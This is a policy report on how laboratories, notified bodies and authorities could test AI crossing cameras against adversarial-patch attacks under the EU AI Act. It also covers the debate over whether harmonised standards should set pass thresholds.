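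The laboratory therefore has to run the sensors together and record what each one detected in every crossing. Some runs should combine an attack that disables one sensor with weather that weakens the other, such as a printed jacket in heavy rain. The laboratory also needs to test an attack aimed at both sensors, such as a patterned jacket with an insulating lining. It should also unplug or cover each sensor in turn to check that the system detects the fault and holds the cars at red.

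There are few published examples of such tests. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists an attack on a driving system that combines several sensors, but the researchers tested the attack only in simulation.

### Testing attack detection

Some systems look for signs of an attack and raise an alert so that the controller can hold the cars at red. The laboratory has to measure how many attacks the system detects, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the lights respond in time. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) scores warnings on ordinary pictures separately from success against real patch attacks, and repeats the attacks with patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels.

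False alarm rates that look small can be unworkable on a street. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard, an earlier defence, raised alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of pictures that contained no attack. At ten frames a second, that is roughly 500 to 1,900 false alerts an hour. The provider could require several alerts in a row before the system responds, but the delay would help a real attacker. The laboratory should therefore test the complete alert rule and run the system for at least a week of ordinary traffic.

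If attacks are rare, most alerts will be false even when the detector is good. Suppose the system detects 99% of attackers, wrongly flags 0.1% of other pedestrians, and one pedestrian in 100,000 is an attacker. Among a million pedestrians, it would raise about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones. If each alert calls out an engineer, the road authority will soon switch the system off. If each alert only keeps traffic at red for an extra 15 seconds, a crossing with 2,000 pedestrians a day would have about two unnecessary holds daily, which seems tolerable.

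Attack detection needs its own adaptive test, in which the tester looks for a pattern that hides the wearer without raising an alert. The tester should also try to trigger alerts, since someone could use them to block the road.

### What another laboratory needs

Repeating even a purely digital test can be difficult. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that described defences and came with code, and managed to run the code for only 46 of them. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. A physical test adds ink, cloth, weather and people, so the test report should record at least:

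- **The system:** the exact version of the detector, its confidence threshold, the tracker's and controller's rules, the camera model and exposure settings, its height and angle, and the state of the lens cover. A copy of the complete software environment should go with it.
- **The attack objects:** the image files, printed sizes, printer, ink and cloth, the lamp's brightness and position, and the results on the reference detector.
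- **The search for attacks:** what the tester knew, the method, the time and computing power spent, how many patterns the tester tried, and how the tester chose the ones used in the runs.
- **The runs:** each person's height, clothing, pace and route, the order of the runs, and the light in lux, the visibility and the rainfall measured during each one. A light level of "3" on a laboratory's own scale is no use elsewhere.
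- **The results:** the video, every detection and signal change, the failures for each attack type and combination, any runs the laboratory discarded and why, and the formula behind the confidence bound.

To avoid helping attackers, the laboratory could leave the image files out of the public report and give them only to other laboratories that repeat the test.

The second laboratory shouldn't expect to record exactly as many failures as the first. If each does 300 runs and the first records no failures while the second records two, chance could easily explain the difference. If the second records six, the probability that all six would occur in its half of the runs by chance is about (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The laboratories should then compare their prints, lighting and camera settings before anyone relies on either result.

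## Who judges the evidence?

For the crossing camera, the provider itself decides whether the results of its test plan satisfy the AI Act, even if a second laboratory has confirmed them.

### The assessment routes

Article 43 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 43*) assigns each type of high-risk system to a conformity assessment procedure. Systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include road traffic, go through internal control. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read the test report before the system goes on sale. The provider can pay a laboratory for an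 opinion, and probably should, but it has no legal status in this procedure.

The biometric systems in point 1, such as a camera that picks out faces in a crowd, follow a different rule. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part. (When the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

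The face recognition company must therefore use an outside assessor because the robustness standard is missing, but nothing changes for the maker of the crossing camera. That seems backwards for physical safety, since agreed attack metrics already exist for biometrics but not for street cameras. The Act's recitals describe the limited use of notified bodies as a choice for the initial phase. The Commission can later extend the notified body procedure to the rest of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

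| System | Who assesses it before sale | Effect of a missing robustness standard |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing camera | The provider | None |
| Camera that identifies faces at a distance | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | A notified body becomes compulsory |
| Lift door | A notified body, under lift law | The notified body has no cited standard to check against |
| Toy that could use harmonised standards instead of a notified body | The manufacturer | A notified body becomes compulsory |
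| Robot cell or car | Depends on the machinery or vehicle rules | Article 43 does not apply |

#### Products with their own procedures

Lifts, toys and medical devices are still assessed under the procedures in their own product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), all four from Germany's national accreditation body, mapped these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They found that some procedures examine the product without auditing the company, while others concentrate on the company's quality system. They argue that an AI system needs both kinds of assessment, because a single inspection can't settle how a system that learns or that nobody can fully explain will behave, so an assessor also has to know how the company deals with surprises.

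The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendment would have added the audit but deleted the notified body's power to test the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would only replace one gap with another. In the final text, the European Union added the audit and kept the power to test. The text also clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it, but those standards (or common specifications) must also cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers can't use this option until the Commission cites a harmonised standard on robustness.

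Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. The AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs that assessment, so Article 15 does not apply to AI in most custom-made devices. Jacobs and colleagues call this gap a failure of legislative design.

### What a notified body may demand

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body's powers include full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. An assessor could use this access to check whether the patches in the provider's test were also in the training set, since that overlap would make the system seem more robust than it is.

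The notified body may also require more evidence or more tests. If a provider had tested only image files with tiny changes, the notified body could ask for tests with printed patches in front of a real camera. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

Access to the trained model is much harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means and then make a reasoned request. This is a problem for adversarial testing, because a sound threat model assumes the attacker has a copy of the detector. Without the model, the notified body would have to use weaker attacks, which tend to make a product look more robust than it is. The simplest solution is probably to order the provider to run the adaptive attacks and hand over the records.

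If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, possibly with conditions. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and may run further tests as part of those audits.

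Changes to the crossing camera get no such outside review. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, but the provider decides whether a change is substantial. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that retrains its detector every month could write the retraining into its original documentation and argue that no single update counts. That argument would be weak if the provider never repeated the attack tests.

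### What the authorities can do after sale

A national market surveillance authority may be the first independent body to examine the crossing camera, after it is already on the street. The authority can demand the documentation and the data sets. It can also get the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, it can acquire a sample of the camera and test it.

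If the camera doesn't comply, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. It can also order measures against a camera that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The second power may matter more for adversarial patches, because the authority could prove danger by filming several people in the same printed jacket while the cars keep getting a green light. It wouldn't have to argue about what "an appropriate level" of robustness means, as it would to prove non-compliance.

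The national authority still supervises the system even if the provider replaces the detector with its own vision-language model. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but the 2026 amendment exempts systems listed in point 2 of Annex III from this arrangement.

### What to rely on without a cited standard

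Until the Commission cites a standard on robustness or cybersecurity, the provider has to justify its own technical solution. It could take its digital tests from IEEE 3129 and its statistics from the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, then add its own physical tests. An authority may find this evidence persuasive, but it doesn't have to presume that the system complies.

The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, which are technical requirements that it adopts itself under Article 41. They give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission may adopt them if, for example, the standards organisations have missed their deadline and no cited standard is likely within a reasonable period. The organisations have missed their deadline, but it is debatable whether a robustness standard is still likely within a reasonable period. In the recitals of the July amendment,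 the European Union described common specifications as delayed too.

The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the amendment extended them to cover the deployer's duties. Its guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements apply to the crossing camera.

#### The Spanish guides

Spain's AI supervisor already offers detailed interim guidance. AESIA (2025) developed its guides in a national pilot and publishes separate ones on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity guide covers attacks. AESIA last revised it in December 2025, and it is not binding.

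AESIA asks providers to list the system's assets and the people who can access them, identify each asset's vulnerabilities, choose controls and review them regularly. For evasion attacks, it recommends a red team that attacks each version of the model with full, partial or no knowledge of it. In one worked example, automated attacks run again whenever the developers change the model. A camera company could use the same method as an inexpensive digital check between physical tests.

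The guide does recognise physical attacks. In another example, cameras record which employees have come to work, and someone wears a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. The system might mistake the wearer for a colleague or fail to find them in its database. AESIA's fictional provider responds with two analysis techniques inside the model and periodic penetration tests. The example does not include a test with a printed T-shirt, and the guide does not specify distances, lighting, the number of wearers or a maximum attack success rate.

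Some of the recommended defences are also weak. The guide includes defensive distillation, which trains a model to respond more smoothly to small changes, but researchers broke it in 2016. It also suggests extra networks to flag adversarial inputs, but adaptive attacks have defeated this type of defence too. AESIA advises providers to avoid widely known models where possible and to disguise the ones they use. This may slow an attacker, but a patch made for one detector often works on others. A provider could follow the guide and still have a camera that fails to detect a person in a patterned jacket, so it should treat the list of controls as a starting point for its own attack tests.

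#### A standard for the assessors

Conformity assessment is the last of the ten subjects on which the European Commission requested standards. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, describes the draft standard, prEN 18285, as a structured framework for assessing more than the technical side of a system. It should help notified bodies and providers that assess their own systems work in a similar way. The draft was still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

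For now there is a CEN-CENELEC technical report that identifies gaps in existing assessment schemes and discusses how EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to high-risk AI. But a framework for assessors can't replace a test method, because two assessors who follow the same steps may still disagree about whether 20 printed jackets are enough for a test.

### Who can run the tests

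The European Commission's proposal for the amendment reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. The Commission also plans guidelines on their competences and designation. The final amendment lets a body designated under several product laws apply only once under the AI Act. Bodies that already assess lifts or medical devices may also assess the AI in them if their earlier designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

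According to the amendment's recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules for lifts begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applications, so the bodies can probably continue, but the Commission should confirm this.

A new annex gives each designation a code. The codes cover the product laws, three kinds of biometric system, and technologies such as image and video processing, but not road traffic. If the Commission made assessment by a notified body compulsory for crossing cameras, it would first have to add a code and wait for a body to qualify under it.

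National accreditation bodies check the assessors' competence, and the standard they use determines what an accreditation is worth:

| Standard | What the accredited body does |
|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs tests and calibrations |
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, services and processes |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits management systems |
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Carries out inspections |

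Europe's accreditation bodies prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the Annex VII procedure because it covers products as well as management systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a body accredited only under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess a technical system. A road authority that wants a laboratory to test jackets in the rain should look for one accredited under EN ISO/IEC 17025 and check which tests the accreditation covers, because a laboratory accredited for measuring radio interference may never have attacked a detector.

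The EU also co-funds four testing and experimentation facilities for AI, in manufacturing, health care, food production and cities. The one for cities, Citcom.ai, is the obvious place to test a street camera. The provider would include the results in its own documentation, but they would not replace the conformity assessment.

#### Testing on a real street

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before sale. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

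The amendment extended Article 60 from Annex III to the products in Section A of Annex I. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for cars, machinery and the other products in Section B, if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission.

At a crossing, nobody can reverse a green light that has already sent a car towards a pedestrian. The provider could instead let the camera make decisions without controlling the lights, which would stay on their old timer. That would work well for collecting data in fog, low sun and winter darkness, but poorly for testing adversarial jackets, because the wearers would have to walk through live traffic and getting signed consent from passers-by would be impractical. Those tests are better done on a closed road, which probably counts as a simulated environment and so falls outside Article 60.

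### What the deployer must do at its own site

The provider tested the camera at certain heights, distances and light levels. The road authority will mount it wherever there is a pole.

Under Article 26, the authority must use the camera according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the authority has reason to think the camera endangers people even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities.

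Article 26 does not explicitly require a test at the site. The closest duty is that deployers must ensure input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control those data. Whoever chooses the pole, the angle and the street lamp arguably controls the pictures, but a road authority could dispute that. Public bodies must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems. The Act exempts systems under point 2, so it doesn't require that assessment for the crossing either.

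AESIA mainly asks deployers to read the manual, train their staff and control who has access. It treats differences between the test and production environments as a vulnerability, but its remedy is identical software and hardware, which won't help when a tree shades half the crossing. More usefully, it asks the provider to supply a dashboard with alarm thresholds. A road authority could set an alarm for a sudden fall in the number of pedestrians detected each night.

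The authority should still run its own short test at every crossing. Thirty different people could walk across in about half an hour, some of them after dark. Even if the detector finds them all, 30 walks are far too few to confirm a failure rate below 1%, so the provider's own tests have to support that claim. But if the camera is so badly placed that the detector misses one person in ten, 30 independent walks have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of producing at least one miss.

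If the instructions allow a mounting height of 4 to 6 metres but the only pole puts the camera at 8, the authority can put up another pole or ask the provider to extend its tests. If the authority retrains the detector on its own footage, that may well count as a substantial modification. The authority would then become the provider in law and have to assess the camera's conformity itself. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must in such cases hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

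The site can also change while the camera stays the same. If the authority replaces its yellow sodium lamps with white LEDs, Article 43 does not require a new assessment, and the provider may never hear about the change. The authority would have to realize on its own that the crossing needs another 30 walks.

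## What is left undefined, and should standards set thresholds?

Two laboratories can get comparable results from a physical test of the crossing camera only if someone first specifies the attacker, the perturbation set, the operating conditions, the unit of failure (such as a frame or a whole crossing), the sample size, the pass level and the events that trigger a retest.

In the table, "left to provider" means the provider, or the laboratory it hires, is expected to make the choice. "Absent" means the provider can follow the document without making the choice. "Unknown" marks points that depend on clauses outside the free sample of prEN 18282.

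| | AI Act | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 24029 | ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Left to provider |
| Perturbation set | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Left to provider | Left to provider |
| Operating conditions | Left to provider | Unknown | Left to provider | Left to provider | Left to provider | Left to provider |
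| Unit of failure | Left to provider | Unknown | Left to provider | Left to provider | Left to provider | Fixed |
| Sample size | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Left to provider |
| Pass level | Left to provider | Unknown | Left to provider | Left to provider | Left to provider | Absent |
| Retest trigger | Left to provider | Unknown | Left to provider | Left to provider | Left to provider | Absent |

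Only one of the 42 cells is fixed. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the biometric standard, counts each attack attempt that the software accepts as genuine. Certification schemes such as FIDO's set the pass levels.

Some of the other cells are judgement calls. The AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against, but it doesn't require the provider to describe who might use one, so "absent" seems the fairer label. The ISO/IEC 24029 column combines Part 2 with the draft of Part 3. Judging by its headings, prEN 18282 will probably at least require the provider to state what the attacker knows and set a pass level.

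### The gaps that matter most at the crossing

Leaving the attacker undefined probably distorts results the most. One of the traffic sign attacks was less than half as successful on other detectors as on the one it was designed for. A provider that can choose its own attacker could therefore more than halve its reported failure rate, without changing the camera, by testing with an attack designed for a different detector.

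A less obvious gap concerns conditions that are partly natural and partly hostile. Suppose the camera misses pedestrians at these rates:

| | Plain coat | Printed jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.1% | 3% |
| Fog | 2% | 40% |

If the provider has set a limit of 5%, the camera passes a fog test with plain coats and a jacket test in clear air. It even passes on average. If 2% of crossings take place in fog, the jacket's overall success rate is

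0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 3.7%.

But an attacker can read a weather forecast and wait for fog, and then the rate is 40%.

The AI Act encourages this mistake by covering conditions such as fog in one paragraph of Article 15 and attacks in the next. The European committee is repeating the split, with robustness in one standard and cybersecurity in another. Before the Act was final, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), which warned of a risk that AI standards and cybersecurity standards would handle trustworthiness, including robustness, separately. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does call for tests of meaningful combinations, but a provider could read that as combining natural conditions, such as fog and darkness, without including an attack.

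An attacker may not need a pattern. Someone who knows that the low sun blinds the camera at six every evening can cross then. Every input is natural, so a test with printed patches would miss the weakness. A fog and glare test would reveal it if the tester reported the result for the worst condition instead of the average.

The third gap is when a system must be retested. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. A more effective adversarial patch increases the risk to a camera system without modifying it, so its publication doesn't trigger a new assessment. The provider must keep reviewing risks after sale, but it decides whether a new patch justifies new tests and how soon to run them.

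### The case for thresholds and named attacks

The clearest support for fixed limits is that some bodies already use them. The FIDO Alliance allows up to 7% of attacks of each type to succeed on its stricter certificates, and UN Regulation 152 allows failures in 10% of pedestrian runs. Both limits were set without scientific evidence of what rate is acceptable.

Comparability is the simplest argument. Suppose one camera manufacturer reports an attack success rate of 4% and another reports 12%. The first used patches from the internet, while the second paid a tester to design patches against its own detector. A road authority that compares only these figures would probably buy the weaker camera.

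The presumption of conformity strengthens the argument from enforcement. If the standard lets providers choose their own limit, a provider that chooses 10% has followed the standard, and the authority must show that 10% isn't "appropriate". If the standard sets both the limit and the test, the authority can buy a camera, repeat the test and compare the figures.

In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for reviewing harmonised standards. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. When officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found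 was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

This does not require standards to set numerical limits. A provider's choice of limit need not be arbitrary if the standard prescribes how to justify it. But a standard that let each provider choose its own patches without any rule for choosing them would be hard to reconcile with the checklist.

### The case against

According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system or how to measure every system's robustness. Bezombes and colleagues likewise note that the right security measures depend on an analysis of each system.

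A single limit would work badly. A lift door that also reopens on contact might be safe with a miss rate of 1%, which would be far too high for the crossing. A limit strict enough for the crossing would burden the lift manufacturer for little benefit.

However, this is only an argument against a single limit for every system. A committee might still be able to set one for pedestrian detectors at traffic lights, and the Joint Research Centre itself expects extra requirements for particular sectors and types of system, such as computer vision.

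A second objection is that the science isn't ready. In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found that some aspects of AI cybersecurity were still being researched and were perhaps too immature to standardise exhaustively, and that existing standards didn't seem to cover metrics for robustness. IEEE 3129 and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 have since supplied formulas, so the lack of metrics is now a weaker objection, but there is still no agreed physical test for street cameras.

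Lists of named attacks go out of date faster than the standards that contain them. EN 18286 took about a year to get from enquiry draft to citation, while an attacker can print a new patch on the day somebody publishes it. Providers can also tune their products to a list. A camera trained on 50 named patches might fail against only one of them, for an official failure rate of 2%, but fail against 20 of 50 new patches, or 40%.

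Supporters of lists reasonably reply that a failure is still informative. A camera that can't cope with 50 well-known adversarial patches shouldn't be deployed, regardless of what a pass would mean. Neither objection to lists applies to weather tests.

Another drawback of thresholds, which gets less attention, is that they also protect the provider. If a standard allowed failures in 7% of attacked crossings, a camera that failed in 6.9% would have the presumption of conformity even if competing cameras failed in only 1%. A committee that wants agreement may well choose a figure that most of the participating companies can already meet.

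### Proposals in between

The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of standards that set core requirements for all systems and refer to other documents for particular types of system. The core requirements would make providers show that their metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". They would also cover the technical conditions and environments needed to measure robustness. The new European biometric specifications already have a similar structure, with general tests and a separate profile for each use.

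A profile for the crossing camera could set the distances, the visibility, the number of walkers and the maximum miss rate. But many profiles would be needed, and each would require people who know the product, whether that is traffic lights, lifts or something else. The committee has struggled to finish even its general standards.

A standard could keep its tests current by requiring tests against a catalogue that a technical body updates, say, every six months. NIST AI 100-2 is the nearest existing document, but it classifies attacks and doesn't specify test objects. The catalogue would also create a legal problem, because the Commission assesses a particular edition of a standard before citing it, and later updates to the catalogue would change the standard's legal effect without a new review. The Commission might solve this by approving each update, but that would be slower. To discourage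 manufacturers from tuning products to the catalogue, the laboratory could add attacks designed against the product itself, as in the plan for the crossing camera.

The least demanding option is mandatory disclosure. A provider could still choose its attacks and its limit, but would have to publish the test conditions and the failure rate for each attack type. ISO/IEC 30107-3 already requires testers to report each attack type separately. Under the AI Act, authorities can see the test reports and deployers get a summary of the expected performance, but other buyers can't compare the details before they choose.

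Disclosure would let a large city write its own limits into a contract. It would be less useful to a small town without an engineer who can interpret the report, and it wouldn't directly help pedestrians, who don't choose the camera. Disclosure still seems worthwhile because it would give a later committee real results on which to base a limit.

### Who decides how many misses are acceptable?

No test can answer this question, because someone has to choose how to trade precision (the share of detections that are real) against recall (the share of real objects detected). Bezombes and colleagues point out that machine learning systems can't reach 100% in both.

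Suppose that with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the crossing camera misses four pedestrians a day and stops traffic needlessly ten times. At 0.3, it misses one and stops traffic needlessly 120 times. An engineer can measure the errors at both settings, but choosing between them requires weighing pedestrians' safety against delays to drivers and bus passengers.

Critics doubt that standards bodies should settle questions like this. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that these bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret the Act's protections for fundamental rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for product laws with enough substance to keep standards bodies from having too much discretion, and for a check that new laws don't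 delegate lawmaking to these bodies.

These criticisms are sometimes given as a reason to keep numbers out of standards, but the company that sells the camera then makes the value judgement instead of a committee, and does so even less publicly. BEUC's position would more naturally lead to limits set in law, or at least to much clearer instructions about the level of protection.

#### The complaint to the Ombudsman

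Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committees.

Euronews (2025) reported the group's count of the members of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

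The two figures are closer than they seem. The group's count leaves 45% outside companies and consultancies, so the gap could be as small as about five percentage points. Part of that gap may depend on whether self-employed consultants count as independents. Outsiders can't easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund both, but the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process. It is usually easier for a company than for a charity to assign an employee to a committee for three years.

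In the letter opening the inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones to ensure the appropriate level of safety and rights protection. Setting a pass level for the crossing camera would be one of those discretionary choices.

#### The Commission's and the standardisers' answers

In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". A year later, it told the Ombudsman that this quotation was incomplete, and accepted responsibility for monitoring the standards work in detail and assessing the final drafts. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them or vote.

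The Commission still maintains that it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. A pass level would make that position hard to maintain. If the committee proposed that a detector may fail in 5% of attacked crossings, the Commission would have to decide whether 5% gives the protection the Act requires. It would then be making the value judgement itself, but later than a legislature would and with less public debate. The European Parliament or a member state could still object to the figure after the standard was cited, and the Commission could restrict or withdraw the citation.

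The Commission rejects applying its expert groups' transparency rules to JTC 21. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude people who work for AI providers, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but publishing the names of experts' employers wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission's argument against disclosure is weaker. It says that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need assessment, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

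CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a draft through a national body. They also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. But the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies.

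The law on public access to standards documents is unsettled. In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes fall outside that ruling because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, says only that the Court did not decide whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

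#### The outcome in November 2026

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and she made several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later.

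The decision supports both the Commission's claim that somebody accountable checks the result and the critics' claim that the public sees too little of how the committee reaches it. It doesn't address whether a standard should contain a pass level.

The Commission could make the decision itself, instead of leaving it to the committee, by writing common specifications. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate and might issue guidance in the meantime.

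The timetable makes openness harder. CEN and CENELEC (2025) promised that the AI standards would be inclusive when they announced exceptional measures to speed them up, but those measures allow publication without a second vote. If the experts added a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors after the enquiry, a pedestrians' association might first see the figure in the published standard, with no record of who had proposed it.
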